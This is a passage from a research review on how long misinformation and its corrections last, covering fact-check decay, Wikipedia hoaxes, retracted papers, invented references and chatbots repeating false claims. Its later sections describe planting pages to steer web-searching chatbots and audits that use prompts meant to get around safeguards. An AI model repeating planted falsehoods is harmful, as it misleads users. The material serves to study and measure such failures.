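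These results are consistent with the partial effect of the deepfake warnings, but they don't show how much belief remains on average after a correction. Ratings of perceived accuracy and credibility come from direct questions about the item, which can miss its continued influence on people's reasoning. The 60 effects are also not 60 independent tests, since each publication contributed between two and three on average.

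The IPIE also found that recent studies report higher credibility for AI-written text, while scepticism towards AI images and video has grown. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* describes text as the more immediate and persuasive risk. The best evidence on residual belief from AI-made items comes from videos, and it is unclear whether false AI-written articles leave more or less residual belief than videos do.

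Hardly any of this research follows people over time. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memory and behaviour, and more than half measured the outcome with no delay. Almost all the evidence on how long corrections last comes from ordinary political and health claims.

### How long corrections last

The most encouraging result comes from *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021), which tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false belief by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while the misinformation raised it by less than 0.07. Most of the fact-checks' effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

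Results from panel surveys about COVID-19 in the United States and Great Britain were less encouraging. Fact-checks of claims such as "antibiotics cure COVID-19" cut the claims' perceived accuracy by 30% in the American sample and 45% in the British one, but neither effect was detectable in the next survey some weeks later. The data rule out a lasting effect larger than about a quarter of the original in the United States and about a third in Great Britain.

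A third set of results, since corrected, comes from eight panel experiments that Coppock and colleagues ran with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election. They originally reported that 66% of a fact-check's effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* (2026) replaces these figures with 48.9% and 34.3%. The 34.3% figure has a 95% confidence interval from −7% to 76%, and the errata withdraw the claim that the effects were still detectable after more than two weeks. Of the six corrections that the researchers followed for that long, one kept almost all of its effect and the other five had no detectable effect left.

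*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two preregistered panel experiments, with 6,983 people, on how the effects of fact-checks change over time. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects largely faded within two weeks. The researchers found no durable "belief echoes", which are a claim's remaining effects on people's attitudes after a correction.

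A correction's effect can mostly fade and still be detectable. If a correction initially lowers belief by 0.59 points and later loses 70% of that effect, 0.18 points remain, which is detectable in a large enough survey. A study should therefore report the share of the effect that remains, with its uncertainty, as well as whether the remainder is statistically significant.

People may lose the benefit of a correction without forgetting it. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from Song's research group, suggests that the correction stops being "top of mind" when people come across the subject again. The second experiment by Chae and colleagues, which corrected two misleading claims, one about Kamala Harris defunding the police and one about Donald Trump cutting Medicare, supports this idea. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public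 Health's *Lessons learned*, the effects weakened after about five to seven days, but lasted up to two weeks among people who received reminders to think about whether the claims were accurate. The reminders did not repeat the fact-check, so people must have retained some of it.

Another approach is to keep sending corrections. In *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, a field experiment in South Africa, Africa Check sent people fact-checks over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. Belief at the end of such a programme reflects a steady supply of corrections, so researchers would have to keep measuring after the last message to find out how quickly the benefit fades.

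### The half-life of a correction

A half-life puts the speed of fading into one number. It is the time a correction's effect takes to fall to half its initial size, where the effect is the difference in belief between people who saw the correction and otherwise similar people who did not. If the effect loses the same proportion every day, then:

Effect after t days = initial effect × (1/2)^(t / h)

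Here h is the half-life in days. Rearranging the formula gives h from any later measurement:

h = t × ln 2 / ln(1 / share of the effect left)

In the corrected election results, 48.9% was left after seven days, which implies a half-life of 6.8 days. In the seven countries where Porter, Velez and Wood questioned people again after two weeks, 39% of the effect remained, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). That implies a half-life of 10.3 days.

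Neither number is a measured half-life, because each depends on the assumption of constant proportional loss. Two survey waves fix the start of the curve and one later point, and many curves pass through both. Suppose a quarter of the effect remains after 14 days:

| Path of the effect | Half gone by | Left after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| The same proportion lost every day | Day 7 | 6% |
| A straight-line decline until nothing is left | Day 9.3 | 0% |
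| A straight-line drop over two days, then no further loss | Day 1.3 | 25% |

The half-lives differ by a factor of seven, and the practical advice about reminders differs too. On the first path, a reminder after a week would arrive when half the effect was gone. On the last path, it would arrive five days too late to prevent the drop, but people who still held the correct belief wouldn't need it.

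More waves help only if each gives a precise estimate. The election study had a third wave, but its interval, from −7% to 76%, is compatible with every path in the table. Asking the same people repeatedly can also distort the result, because asking whether a claim is true works much like an accuracy reminder. Chae and colleagues treated the delay as an experimental treatment. If each person answers only once, after a randomly chosen delay, researchers can trace the curve without reminding anyone.

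Even a precise curve can mislead, because belief also changes in the uncorrected group. In the example of the mayor, the correction initially lowers belief from 40% to 15%, an effect of 25 points. Two weeks later, belief in the uncorrected group may have fallen to 25% as people forget the recording or hear elsewhere that it was forged. If the corrected group is still at 15%, the effect has shrunk to 10 points, a loss of 60%, and the residue has risen from 29% to 50%, even though belief in the bribe has not increased in the corrected group.

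Suppose instead that the uncorrected group stays at 40% and the corrected group rises from 15% to 30%. The effect again shrinks from 25 points to 10, but this time the false belief has returned in the corrected group. A study needs to report belief in each group at each date to distinguish the two cases.

Research ethics makes this difficult. Porter, Velez and Wood gave everyone who had seen misinformation a fact-check at the end of the first survey, so two weeks later they had no exposed but uncorrected group. They could compare the corrected group only with people who had never seen the claim in the experiment, which leaves the usual formula without a current value for E. One solution is to keep the misinformation's original effect as the denominator and report changes in residual belief relative to it.

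### AI dialogues as corrections

Most corrections give everyone the same text, but a chatbot can respond to each person's reasons for believing a claim. In 2024 Costello and colleagues asked people to explain why they believed a conspiracy theory, and then had an AI model argue against those reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth, and the reduction was still there two months later. The effects of most fact-checks have faded much sooner, although those studies used different claims and measures.

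A fall of a fifth still leaves most of the belief in place. If someone's confidence in a theory drops from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, the residue is 80% if people who had never heard of the theory would score 0, and 73% if they would score 20. The experiment had no such comparison group, and one would be hard to find for well-known conspiracy theories.

Later work supports the original result and helps to explain it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the effect disappeared when the AI tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the dialogues worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The effect seems to depend more on the facts presented than on their coming from a machine.

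Rani and colleagues asked whether such conversations also teach people to recognise new falsehoods. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, 67 people took part in sessions where they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot, judged them again, and judged new items without help.

With the chatbot, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. But there was no sign of a lasting gain in skill. Accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy on the new items at the end of a session fell by 15.3 points over the same period, almost entirely because people missed more of the fakes.

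The change at the start of sessions was smaller and uncertain, which suggests that part of the decline later in sessions was temporary, caused by tiredness or by relying on the chatbot a few minutes earlier. The study had no group that judged news for a month without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. The researchers had also removed the six of 55 items that their system misjudged, so the 21-point gain applies to a chatbot that was right about the remaining items. A less reliable chatbot would correct fewer errors and add some of its own.

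A chatbot's conversational style may affect learning. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they received help (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse (−0.31). These results are exploratory, and because many conversational strategies were compared, some would correlate with accuracy by chance. It is also unclear which caused which, because a chatbot may ask more questions of people who already reason well.

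## How long false material stays in encyclopedias and scientific papers

A false sentence in an encyclopedia or a journal can mislead new readers long after the people who first heard the claim have stopped believing it. Three measures describe how long such an error lasts and how much people use it. Survival time is the time from when a false entry appears in the record until someone removes or visibly corrects it. Exposure is the number of views, or citations for a scientific paper, that the entry receives during that time. Later citations are those a paper receives after the journal retracts (formally withdraws) it.

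An error that is corrected quickly can still be seen more often than one that lasts for years. A hoax that stays up for 1,000 days on a page with ten views a day gets 10,000 views, while a false sentence that stays up for one day on a page with 50,000 daily views gets five times as many.

### Hoaxes on Wikipedia

The usual benchmark is a 2016 study by Kumar, West and Leskovec, which *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) summarises. They collected hoaxes from lists compiled by Wikipedia's community. Editors caught 92% of them within a day, but 1% lasted more than a year.

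Out of 100 hoaxes, eight lasted more than a day and one lasted more than a year. A hoax that survives its first day therefore has a 12.5% chance of lasting a year, compared with 1% for a new hoax. Kumar and colleagues found that the chance of remaining undetected keeps rising with age, probably because editors focus on new material. Hoaxes also had fewer readers than genuine articles and contained fewer links, so their exposure is lower than their survival times alone would suggest.

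These figures don't apply to vandalism in general, because hoaxes are meant to look genuine, while much vandalism is crude enough for software to spot. According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*, the bot ClueBot was already using simple rules to look for vandalism in 2007, and its 2010 successor uses machine learning.

### AI-written articles and the speedy-deletion rule

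AI-written articles look genuine, as hoaxes do, but their authors often mean no harm. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two AI detectors on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024. The detectors, set to wrongly flag about 1% of human-written articles, flagged about 5% of the new ones. Roughly one of those five percentage points could therefore be false alarms, though the detectors also miss some AI text.

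AI-written text is not always false. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Wiki Education, an organisation that brings students and other newcomers to Wikipedia, ran all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022 through an AI detector, which flagged 178. Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two thirds failed verification, meaning that they cited a real source that did not contain the claim. Such a claim may still be true, so the time it stays on Wikipedia measures how long an unsupported claim survives, not necessarily a false one.

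Staff carried out this review in the summer of 2025, so any article from early 2023 that no one had questioned before then had stood for about two years. From the autumn, Wiki Education checked new edits almost immediately, and staff removed flagged text as soon as they could. That must have considerably shortened the time such text stayed up, although the organisation gives no average.

The best Wikipedia-wide count of suspected AI text comes from a warning banner that editors place on pages they believe contain it. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,882 placements on 11,780 pages between October 2024 and September 2026. The banner warns readers but leaves the text in place, so the count does not show how quickly editors remove the text.

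Until August 2025, deleting a Wikipedia article normally required a seven-day discussion, during which the article stayed up. A speedy-deletion rule adopted that month lets an administrator skip the discussion if the text shows clear signs of unreviewed AI output, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. One such sign is a leftover phrase addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your article about…".

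The rule shortens the time between noticing an article and deleting it, but not the time before anyone notices. An AI-written article that an editor spots on its first day might now last hours instead of a week. If nobody spots it for 60 days, it still lasts 60 days, down from 67.

The rule also covers few articles. According to Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, it accepts only the leftover phrases and two kinds of faulty citation as indicators, because these are the hardest to dispute. Most of the articles that Wiki Education reviewed cited real and relevant sources, so the rule would probably have missed many of them. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded the volunteer group that cleans up AI text, called the rule a "band-aid".

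Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that Wikipedia's English edition banned adding text from chatbots in March 2026, with exceptions for translation and minor copyediting. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, editors can also undo the contributions of people with a history of AI use without reviewing each one, and can propose articles written mainly by such a person for deletion after five days. This makes removal faster, but nobody has established that the removed text was wrong, so a study of survival times needs to record why each text was removed.

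### Retraction delays and later citations

False findings in journals usually last much longer than hoaxes. Older studies cited in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) put the time from publication to retraction at 28 to 40 months for misconduct and 23 to 24 months for honest mistakes. The median was longer, at 1,926.5 days (5.3 years), for the retracted papers cited on Wikipedia in the data behind *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*. That sample overrepresents slow retractions, because a paper that stands for longer has more time to be cited there.

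Retraction delays for AI-written papers will look shorter than they really are for some years. A paper published in January 2025 and retracted by December 2026 can't have a delay of more than 23 months. Similar papers that journals retract in 2030 are not yet in the data, so the average delay will rise as they are added.

Researchers cite papers less often after retraction, but they don't stop citing them. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) cites an estimate that retraction cuts citations by about 60% compared with papers that were not retracted. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports a 2021 finding by Hsiao and Schneider that only 5.4% of the passages citing retracted papers mentioned the retraction.

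Together, these figures suggest that a paper which would have gathered 100 further citations gathers about 40 after retraction, and about 38 of those don't mention the retraction. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different sets of papers. A citation without a warning may also do little harm, for instance if it appears in a list of earlier work and the citing paper's conclusions don't depend on it. Some citing authors will have finished writing before the retraction appeared.

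Citations fall more after a retraction if the paper was well known. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared retracted papers with similar unretracted ones and found that the most cited retracted papers lost the largest share of their later citations. These papers also received more online attention when they were retracted, which may be how other researchers heard about it. An obscure retracted paper has fewer readers, but they are less likely to learn that it is wrong.

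### Invented references and AI-written papers

Invented references are easier to count than false findings, because a cited work either exists or does not. Zhao and colleagues found that by August 2025, invented references accounted for 0.21% of all references on the biology server bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, so retracting the few worst papers would leave most of the invented references in place.

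Invented references have also become more common in conference papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of these came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found 3 in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

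Estimates of how many references are invented depend heavily on the method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* reports that the Lancet study by Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers, or about 1.4 per affected paper. The study's rate for early 2026 was one affected paper in 277. Assuming about 50 references per paper, that is roughly one invented reference in 9,700. Zhao and colleagues put the share in PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical journal articles, at 0.27%, or one in 370.

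These estimates differ by a factor of about 26, even though the lower one is for a later date. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues' figure is a statistical excess, whereas counting only individually confirmed cases gives much smaller numbers. In the computing education audit, researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and could show that 30 were invented. The true figure for biomedicine may well lie between the two estimates. A study of recovery has to use the same method throughout.

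AI-written papers are harder to count because no database can establish whether AI wrote a paragraph. The certain cases are those in which someone carelessly left traces of a chatbot's replies in the text. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes two such papers that passed peer review. The traces included an apology for having no access to patient data. Both papers are now labeled "REMOVED".

### The spread of "vegetative electron microscopy"

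Most errors are hard to trace between documents because a false number looks much like a true one. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is easier to trace. No such technique exists, so researchers can search for the phrase and treat almost every use as an error. The dates below come from *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) and from Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that tracks withdrawn papers.

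| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950s | A journal prints "vegetative" and "electron microscopy" in neighbouring columns, which later scanning runs together |
| 2017 and 2019 | Two Iranian papers use the phrase, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot |
| November 2022 | A Russian chemist flags the phrase in a paper published that year |
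| February 2024 | A new paper in an Elsevier journal uses it |
| 2024 | Springer Nature retracts the paper flagged in 2022 |
| February 2025 | Elsevier defends the wording in its own journal |
| April 2025 | Elsevier has issued a correction, and Google Scholar finds the phrase in 22 papers |

At least 13 months passed between the chemist's public comment and the retraction, so most of the delay in that case came after detection. Another publisher, MDPI, changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in one of its papers. That brings the total to one retraction and two corrections, compared with 22 papers that contained the phrase in April 2025. For most of those papers, only the minimum time the phrase survived is known.

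Snoswell and colleagues think AI helped spread the nonsense phrase. When they gave language models snippets from the original papers, GPT-3 completed them with the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. AI is therefore a plausible source of the phrase in later papers, but the test can't show where any particular author got it. Someone translating from Farsi could make the same mistake without AI or any earlier paper.

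A tool called the Problematic Paper Screener now searches 130 million articles every week for this and other known oddities. It cannot find an error that nobody has noticed yet.

### Errors that nobody has found

Survival time can be measured only for errors that somebody has found. This detection bias is more serious than right-censoring, where the analyst at least knows that the uncorrected item exists. A Kaplan–Meier estimate can't account for an undiscovered hoax because the hoax isn't in the data.

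Suppose Wikipedia has received 1,000 hoaxes and editors have found 900. At the survival rates Kumar and colleagues reported, nine of those 900 lasted more than a year. If the 100 undiscovered hoaxes have also stood for more than a year, the true share is 109 in 1,000, or about 11%, rather than the 1% calculated from discovered hoaxes alone.

The gap may be much larger in science. In April, Retraction Watch (2025) counted more than 58,000 retractions in its database, for all reasons. Analysts believe the literature contains hundreds of thousands of fake papers.

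Changes in search effort can also look like changes in contamination. Editors placed about 190 AI banners a month on Wikipedia up to November 2025 and about 920 a month afterwards. But three people placed 70% of all the banners, so much of the rise could reflect how they spent their time.

A random audit avoids this problem by choosing entries whether or not anyone suspects them. Wiki Education came close when it ran every article through a detector, but its staff checked only the 178 that were flagged, and it acknowledges that it has no good way to assess what the detector misses. Checking a random tenth of the other 2,900 articles would have given an estimate. If six of those 290 had failed verification, the estimate would be about 60 bad articles beyond the 120 or so already found, with a plausible range of roughly 20 to 130.

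Wikipedia keeps every past version of a page, so auditors can also date each error they find. They can't simply average those ages, because an audit on a single day is far more likely to catch an error that lasts for years than one that lasts an hour. If errors enter and leave at a steady rate, a better estimate is:

Average survival time = errors now standing / errors entering per day

For example, if an audit of the whole encyclopedia implies that it contains 5,000 false entries, and an audit of new text implies that 100 are added each day, a false entry lasts 50 days on average. The formula underestimates this average when errors are arriving faster every month, as invented references are.

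Planting errors would give a more direct answer. If researchers insert 200 false statements and 30 are still there after a month, 15% survived, including any that nobody would ever have found. But the researchers would be contaminating the record to measure it. Readers who never agreed to take part could act on the false statements, volunteers would spend time removing them, and copies could outlast the experiment. Planted claims can spread far, as when chatbots presented the invented disease bixonimania as real. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) notes that Wikipedia has a page titled "Do not create hoaxes".

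Researchers who plant errors in an online encyclopedia could limit the harm by choosing trivial facts, getting permission from the site and removing whatever is left after 48 hours. But they then couldn't measure how long the remaining errors would have lasted, and the errors that last for months matter most. Researchers who withdraw fake papers as soon as a journal accepts them can't measure how long errors last either. In 2013, John Bohannon sent a deliberately flawed paper to 304 open-access publishers and 157 accepted it, which measures only how well journals screen papers.

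### When the source is corrected and its copies are not

Researchers can use retractions to study how long false material survives, without planting any themselves. Each retraction puts a known error on a public list with a date, whether or not Wikipedia's editors have noticed. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* used such a list to find 1,181 citations of retracted papers in the English edition. Of these, 845 needed repair because editors had added them before the retraction (608) or afterwards without a warning in the text (237).

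The researchers timed 762 of the 845, leaving out those that editors had dealt with before the official retraction. Allowing for the 278 that were still uncorrected when observation ended in October 2024, the median time to correction was 1,344 days, or 3.7 years, though it varied widely by field.

| Field of the retracted paper | Citations timed | Median days until correction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 |
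| Social sciences | 60 | 724 |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 |

These times depend on what counts as a correction. The researchers counted a citation as corrected only if editors removed it or put a warning in the main text. RetractionBot, a program that adds warnings to the reference list, had flagged 59% of the citations at some point while they awaited repair. Counting those flags as corrections would shorten the survival times, but many readers never look at the references. Editors repaired citations faster after the bot had flagged them.

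Heavily cited papers took longer to correct on Wikipedia, although they lose the most citations in journals. The researchers suggest that editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

Exposure is harder to measure than survival time. Wikipedia articles with uncorrected citations had gathered more than 250 million views, but most visitors to a long article never reach a particular sentence. If one in a hundred did, the exposure would be about 2.5 million views. The total also depends on a simple search for words such as "retract", which is less accurate than the manual checks used for the survival times.

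Editors added 573 of the 1,181 citations after the source had been retracted, and 41% of those carried no warning. A study that followed only the citations that existed on the day of the retraction would have missed the 573 added later.

Even this list misses some copies, because the researchers found the citations through each paper's digital identifier. They could not detect sentences that repeat a finding without citing the paper, or that cite a newspaper report of it instead. Errors can also return through news reports. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* describes cases, documented as early as 2009, in which news media picked up fabricated claims from Wikipedia, which later cited the news reports as its source.

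## How long AI systems keep repeating a corrected claim

An AI system composes a new answer each time, so researchers have to estimate its recovery from samples of answers. A correction to a Wikipedia page, by contrast, reaches every later reader of the page. How quickly an AI system recovers depends largely on how the false claim gets into its answers.

### Training data and live search

A false claim can enter an answer through the text used to train the model, or through a web search the system runs to answer a question. A correction takes much longer to reach answers through training data than through search. A correction published after training doesn't change the numerical settings the model learned from its training text, so the developer has to train the model further or replace it, using data in which the correction carries enough weight. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots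 would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Morgan Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers about false claims.

Live search can pick up a new page within days. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, invented 56 claims, put each on a single web page, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Google indexed the pages within 48 hours if they were on an established site or the researchers submitted them by hand. AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, took ten days to find the pages on the established site. At 25 days after launch, unsubmitted pages on new sites influenced none of the 135 answers about them. A correction has to go through the same steps, so one on an obscure website may never reach an answer.

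*How Margaret Sullivan's erroneous slip of the tongue* (Kennedy, 2025) describes a case in which AI search quickly spread an error and then its correction. Sullivan, a media critic, mistakenly said on the economist Paul Krugman's podcast that Patrick Soon-Shiong, who owns the Los Angeles Times, had attended Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration. Google's AI Overview repeated the error almost immediately and cited the conversation. Sullivan then published a correction in a newsletter. When Kennedy asked about Soon-Shiong's attendance, the AI Overview gave the correct answer, explained the mistake and linked to the newsletter.

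Krugman's site still carried the error at that point, so the AI answer was correct before its source was. The circumstances were favourable, since the person who made the mistake also corrected it by name. Kennedy gives no times, so the exact recovery time is unknown, and other people who asked may have got a different answer.

### Defining recovery for AI answers

To measure recovery time, researchers can start the clock when the correction appears. At regular intervals they put the same questions to the same chatbots, each in a new conversation, and sort the answers into three groups:

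- **Repeat:** the answer contains the false claim and doesn't reject it.
- **Reject:** the answer makes clear that the claim is false.
- **Omit:** the answer leaves the claim out, or the chatbot declines to answer.

Hedged answers are the hardest to classify. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The chatbot attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunks. An older NewsGuard audit, described by Axios, put them in a separate category, "Repeats with Caution". Under the definitions above they are repeats, because a reader who stops early learns only the false claim, but the caveats are worth counting separately.

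A workable stopping rule is to call a chatbot recovered when researchers can be 95% confident, on two consecutive dates, that it repeats the claim in fewer than 5% of answers. Suppose they collect 100 answers a week:

| Days since the correction | Repeat | Reject | Omit | Upper limit for the true repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 25 | 15 | 68% |
| 7 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 28% |
| 14 | 4 | 56 | 40 | 9% |
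| 21 | 1 | 57 | 42 | 4.7% |
| 28 | 0 | 58 | 42 | 3.0% |

On day 14 the observed rate is below 5%, but the true rate could easily be 9%. The chatbot first passes on day 21, and the day 28 result confirms this. Recovery happened between day 14 and day 21, so a report should give both dates. If the chatbot doesn't pass before the study ends, its recovery time is right-censored, like that of an item that has no verdict yet.

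The rule also sets a minimum sample. Putting the upper limit below 5% takes 59 answers if none repeats the claim, and 93 if one does. The 5% threshold suits a newly invented claim, which no chatbot repeated beforehand. For an old misconception that chatbots already repeated in 10% of answers, the target should be that earlier level.

In this example, the chatbot has stopped spreading the claim by day 21 but rejects it in only 57% of answers. Someone who saw the claim elsewhere and asks about it may not learn that it is false. A company can produce this result deliberately. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had led to failures in Bing's AI summaries, Bing stopped producing summaries for those questions, so their repeat rate fell to zero without any correct answers.

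### Random variation, wording and language

Chatbots can give different answers to the same question even when nothing on the web has changed. In 2026 ChatGPT told Nature that bixonimania, an invented skin condition, was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later it described the disease as real, according to Futurism. An observer who asked only on the first day would have recorded a recovery. If a chatbot repeats a claim in 30% of its answers, a tester who asks once has a 70% chance of missing it, and one who asks five times still has a 17% chance.

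Guerra and colleagues asked their questions daily and accepted a day's results as final once at least 80% of the outcomes matched the previous run, which took 25 days. Up to a fifth of the outcomes could therefore still change from one day to the next without any correction.

The wording of a question also has some effect on the answers. The researchers wrote neutral, excited and sceptical versions of each question. Planted material appeared in 34% of answers to the excited versions, 31% for the neutral ones and 28% for the sceptical ones, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Adding two phrases from the planted page to the neutral question raised the rate to 39%. Sceptical wording made more difference to how often answers included warnings. Of the answers that used the planted material, 41% carried a warning or a hedge when the question was sceptical, compared with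 16% when it was neutral.

A study therefore needs to fix its questions in advance and use the same mix on every date. If researchers start with leading questions and switch to neutral ones, the repeat rate may fall without any recovery. They should also keep some questions secret. Google told NPR that it had updated some of its answers since the test. An updated answer to a published question does not show how the system handles the same claim when the question is worded differently.

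A chatbot's answers can also depend on the language used. NPR describes a study in Nature in which chatbots answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A claim could thus disappear from English answers but survive in another language. But chatbots can also carry corrections across languages. Digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield told NPR about conspiracy theories where the chatbot found the only debunk, which was in Turkish, and summarised it in English. The stopping rule should apply to each language separately, because an average across languages could hide one where the claim persists.

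### What the NewsGuard audits measure

The best-known figures on how often chatbots repeat false claims come from NewsGuard. According to Dataconomy (2025), NewsGuard tests each chatbot on ten false claims, using three prompts for each claim. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes it is true, and a malicious prompt tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards. This produces 30 answers per chatbot, or about 300 for the ten or eleven leading products.

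NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives the rates for August 2024 and August 2025. The July 2025 figures come from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and the January figures come from its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
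| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | more than 28% | not given | not given |

The debunking rates for the two August audits were calculated by subtracting the other columns from 100%. Chatbots repeated false claims almost twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier, but they also debunked them more often. Both rates could rise because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the answers they gave, the share repeating a false claim rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. NewsGuard blames the increase in false claims on live web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about the news but also exposes them to sites that publish propaganda.

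The choice of claims probably has a large effect on the rate. Between July and August 2025 the rate rose by 15 percentage points, nearly as much as in the whole year to August, and chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month. Rates for individual products are even less certain because each is based on only 30 answers. Euronews (2025) reported 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection's Pi, so the gap between Claude and Gemini is two answers.

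NewsGuard retested the same 11 products in May 2026, but the public summary of that edition of its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives no overall rate. The newest published result is from July 2026, when NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. This test included no malicious prompts and covered only state-backed claims, so it does not show whether chatbots have improved since January.

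Companies have since replaced many of the models in these audits. NewsGuard also sells related services, and its account of the August 2025 audit promotes its "red-teaming" (testing a system by trying to make it fail). This commercial interest is a reason to want NewsGuard to publish the prompts and answers in full, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

The main limitation of these audits for measuring recovery is that each edition uses new claims, so they can't show how long chatbots keep repeating any one claim. NewsGuard's *Reality Gap Index* has the same limitation. An audit that tests ten new claims each time might find a 30% repeat rate in every edition, whether chatbots all stop repeating a claim three weeks after its correction or never stop. A fall in the rate could come from easier claims, better models or faster corrections.

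NewsGuard could measure recovery with little extra work by continuing to ask about old claims. Testing the same 11 chatbots on January's ten claims in every later audit would take 330 more answers each time, and after a year it would show which claims the chatbots had stopped repeating and roughly when.

### False claims planted as a test

Researchers who invent a claim know exactly when it entered the record, where it came from and that it is false. Guerra and colleagues ran the most systematic test of this kind, with 56 claims that included a fictional spice at a food fair and a supposed reason why small aircraft at an air show were painted red. They asked three chatbots three versions of each question. Planted material appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, usually with a link to the page containing it.

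| Where the page was | Answers | Share showing planted material |
|---|---|---|
| Established site | 180 | 56% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 189 | 29% |
| New site, not submitted | 135 | 0% |

These rates apply to subjects with almost no other coverage on the web. A false claim about a well-known event would appear alongside accurate pages, so its rate would probably be lower.

The study measures how claims get into answers, but it also makes it possible to measure how long they persist, because the researchers took all the pages offline when they had finished. Asking the same 504 questions at intervals from that day would produce a recovery curve with a known starting point. It could also help to separate the two routes. Repeats that depend on search should fade as search engines drop the missing pages. If a claim faded and then returned with a new model, a crawler probably copied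 the page into the training data before it went offline.

Two less formal tests give some evidence of what happened later. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a made-up blog post praising his own hot-dog eating. According to Gizmodo, within 24 hours Gemini, Google's AI Overview and ChatGPT were naming him among the tech journalists who could eat the most hot dogs, but Claude was not. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the case in its incident database as *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). When Gizmodo asked about such journalists, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating.

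It is unclear why the answer changed. Google may have intervened, or news reports about the prank may have displaced the blog post in its search results. Most false claims don't get that kind of publicity, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary one would disappear.

The bixonimania hoax lasted far longer. Its inventors published two blog posts and two fake research reports in early 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine, and the preprint server has since removed the reports. About two years later, in 2026, ChatGPT still described the disease as real in one of its answers. The time since the correction is shorter and harder to establish, because it depends on when the server removed the reports and when the hoax became public. It is also unclear whether the claim came from training data or from a page that was still online.

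The difference between the two cases is consistent with search recovering faster than training data, but doesn't prove it, because the claims also differed. The hot-dog claim was a joke on one personal website, while bixonimania was presented as medical research and had several sources. A proper comparison would require planting similar claims and testing each chatbot with web search on and off.

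### When AI-written articles become sources

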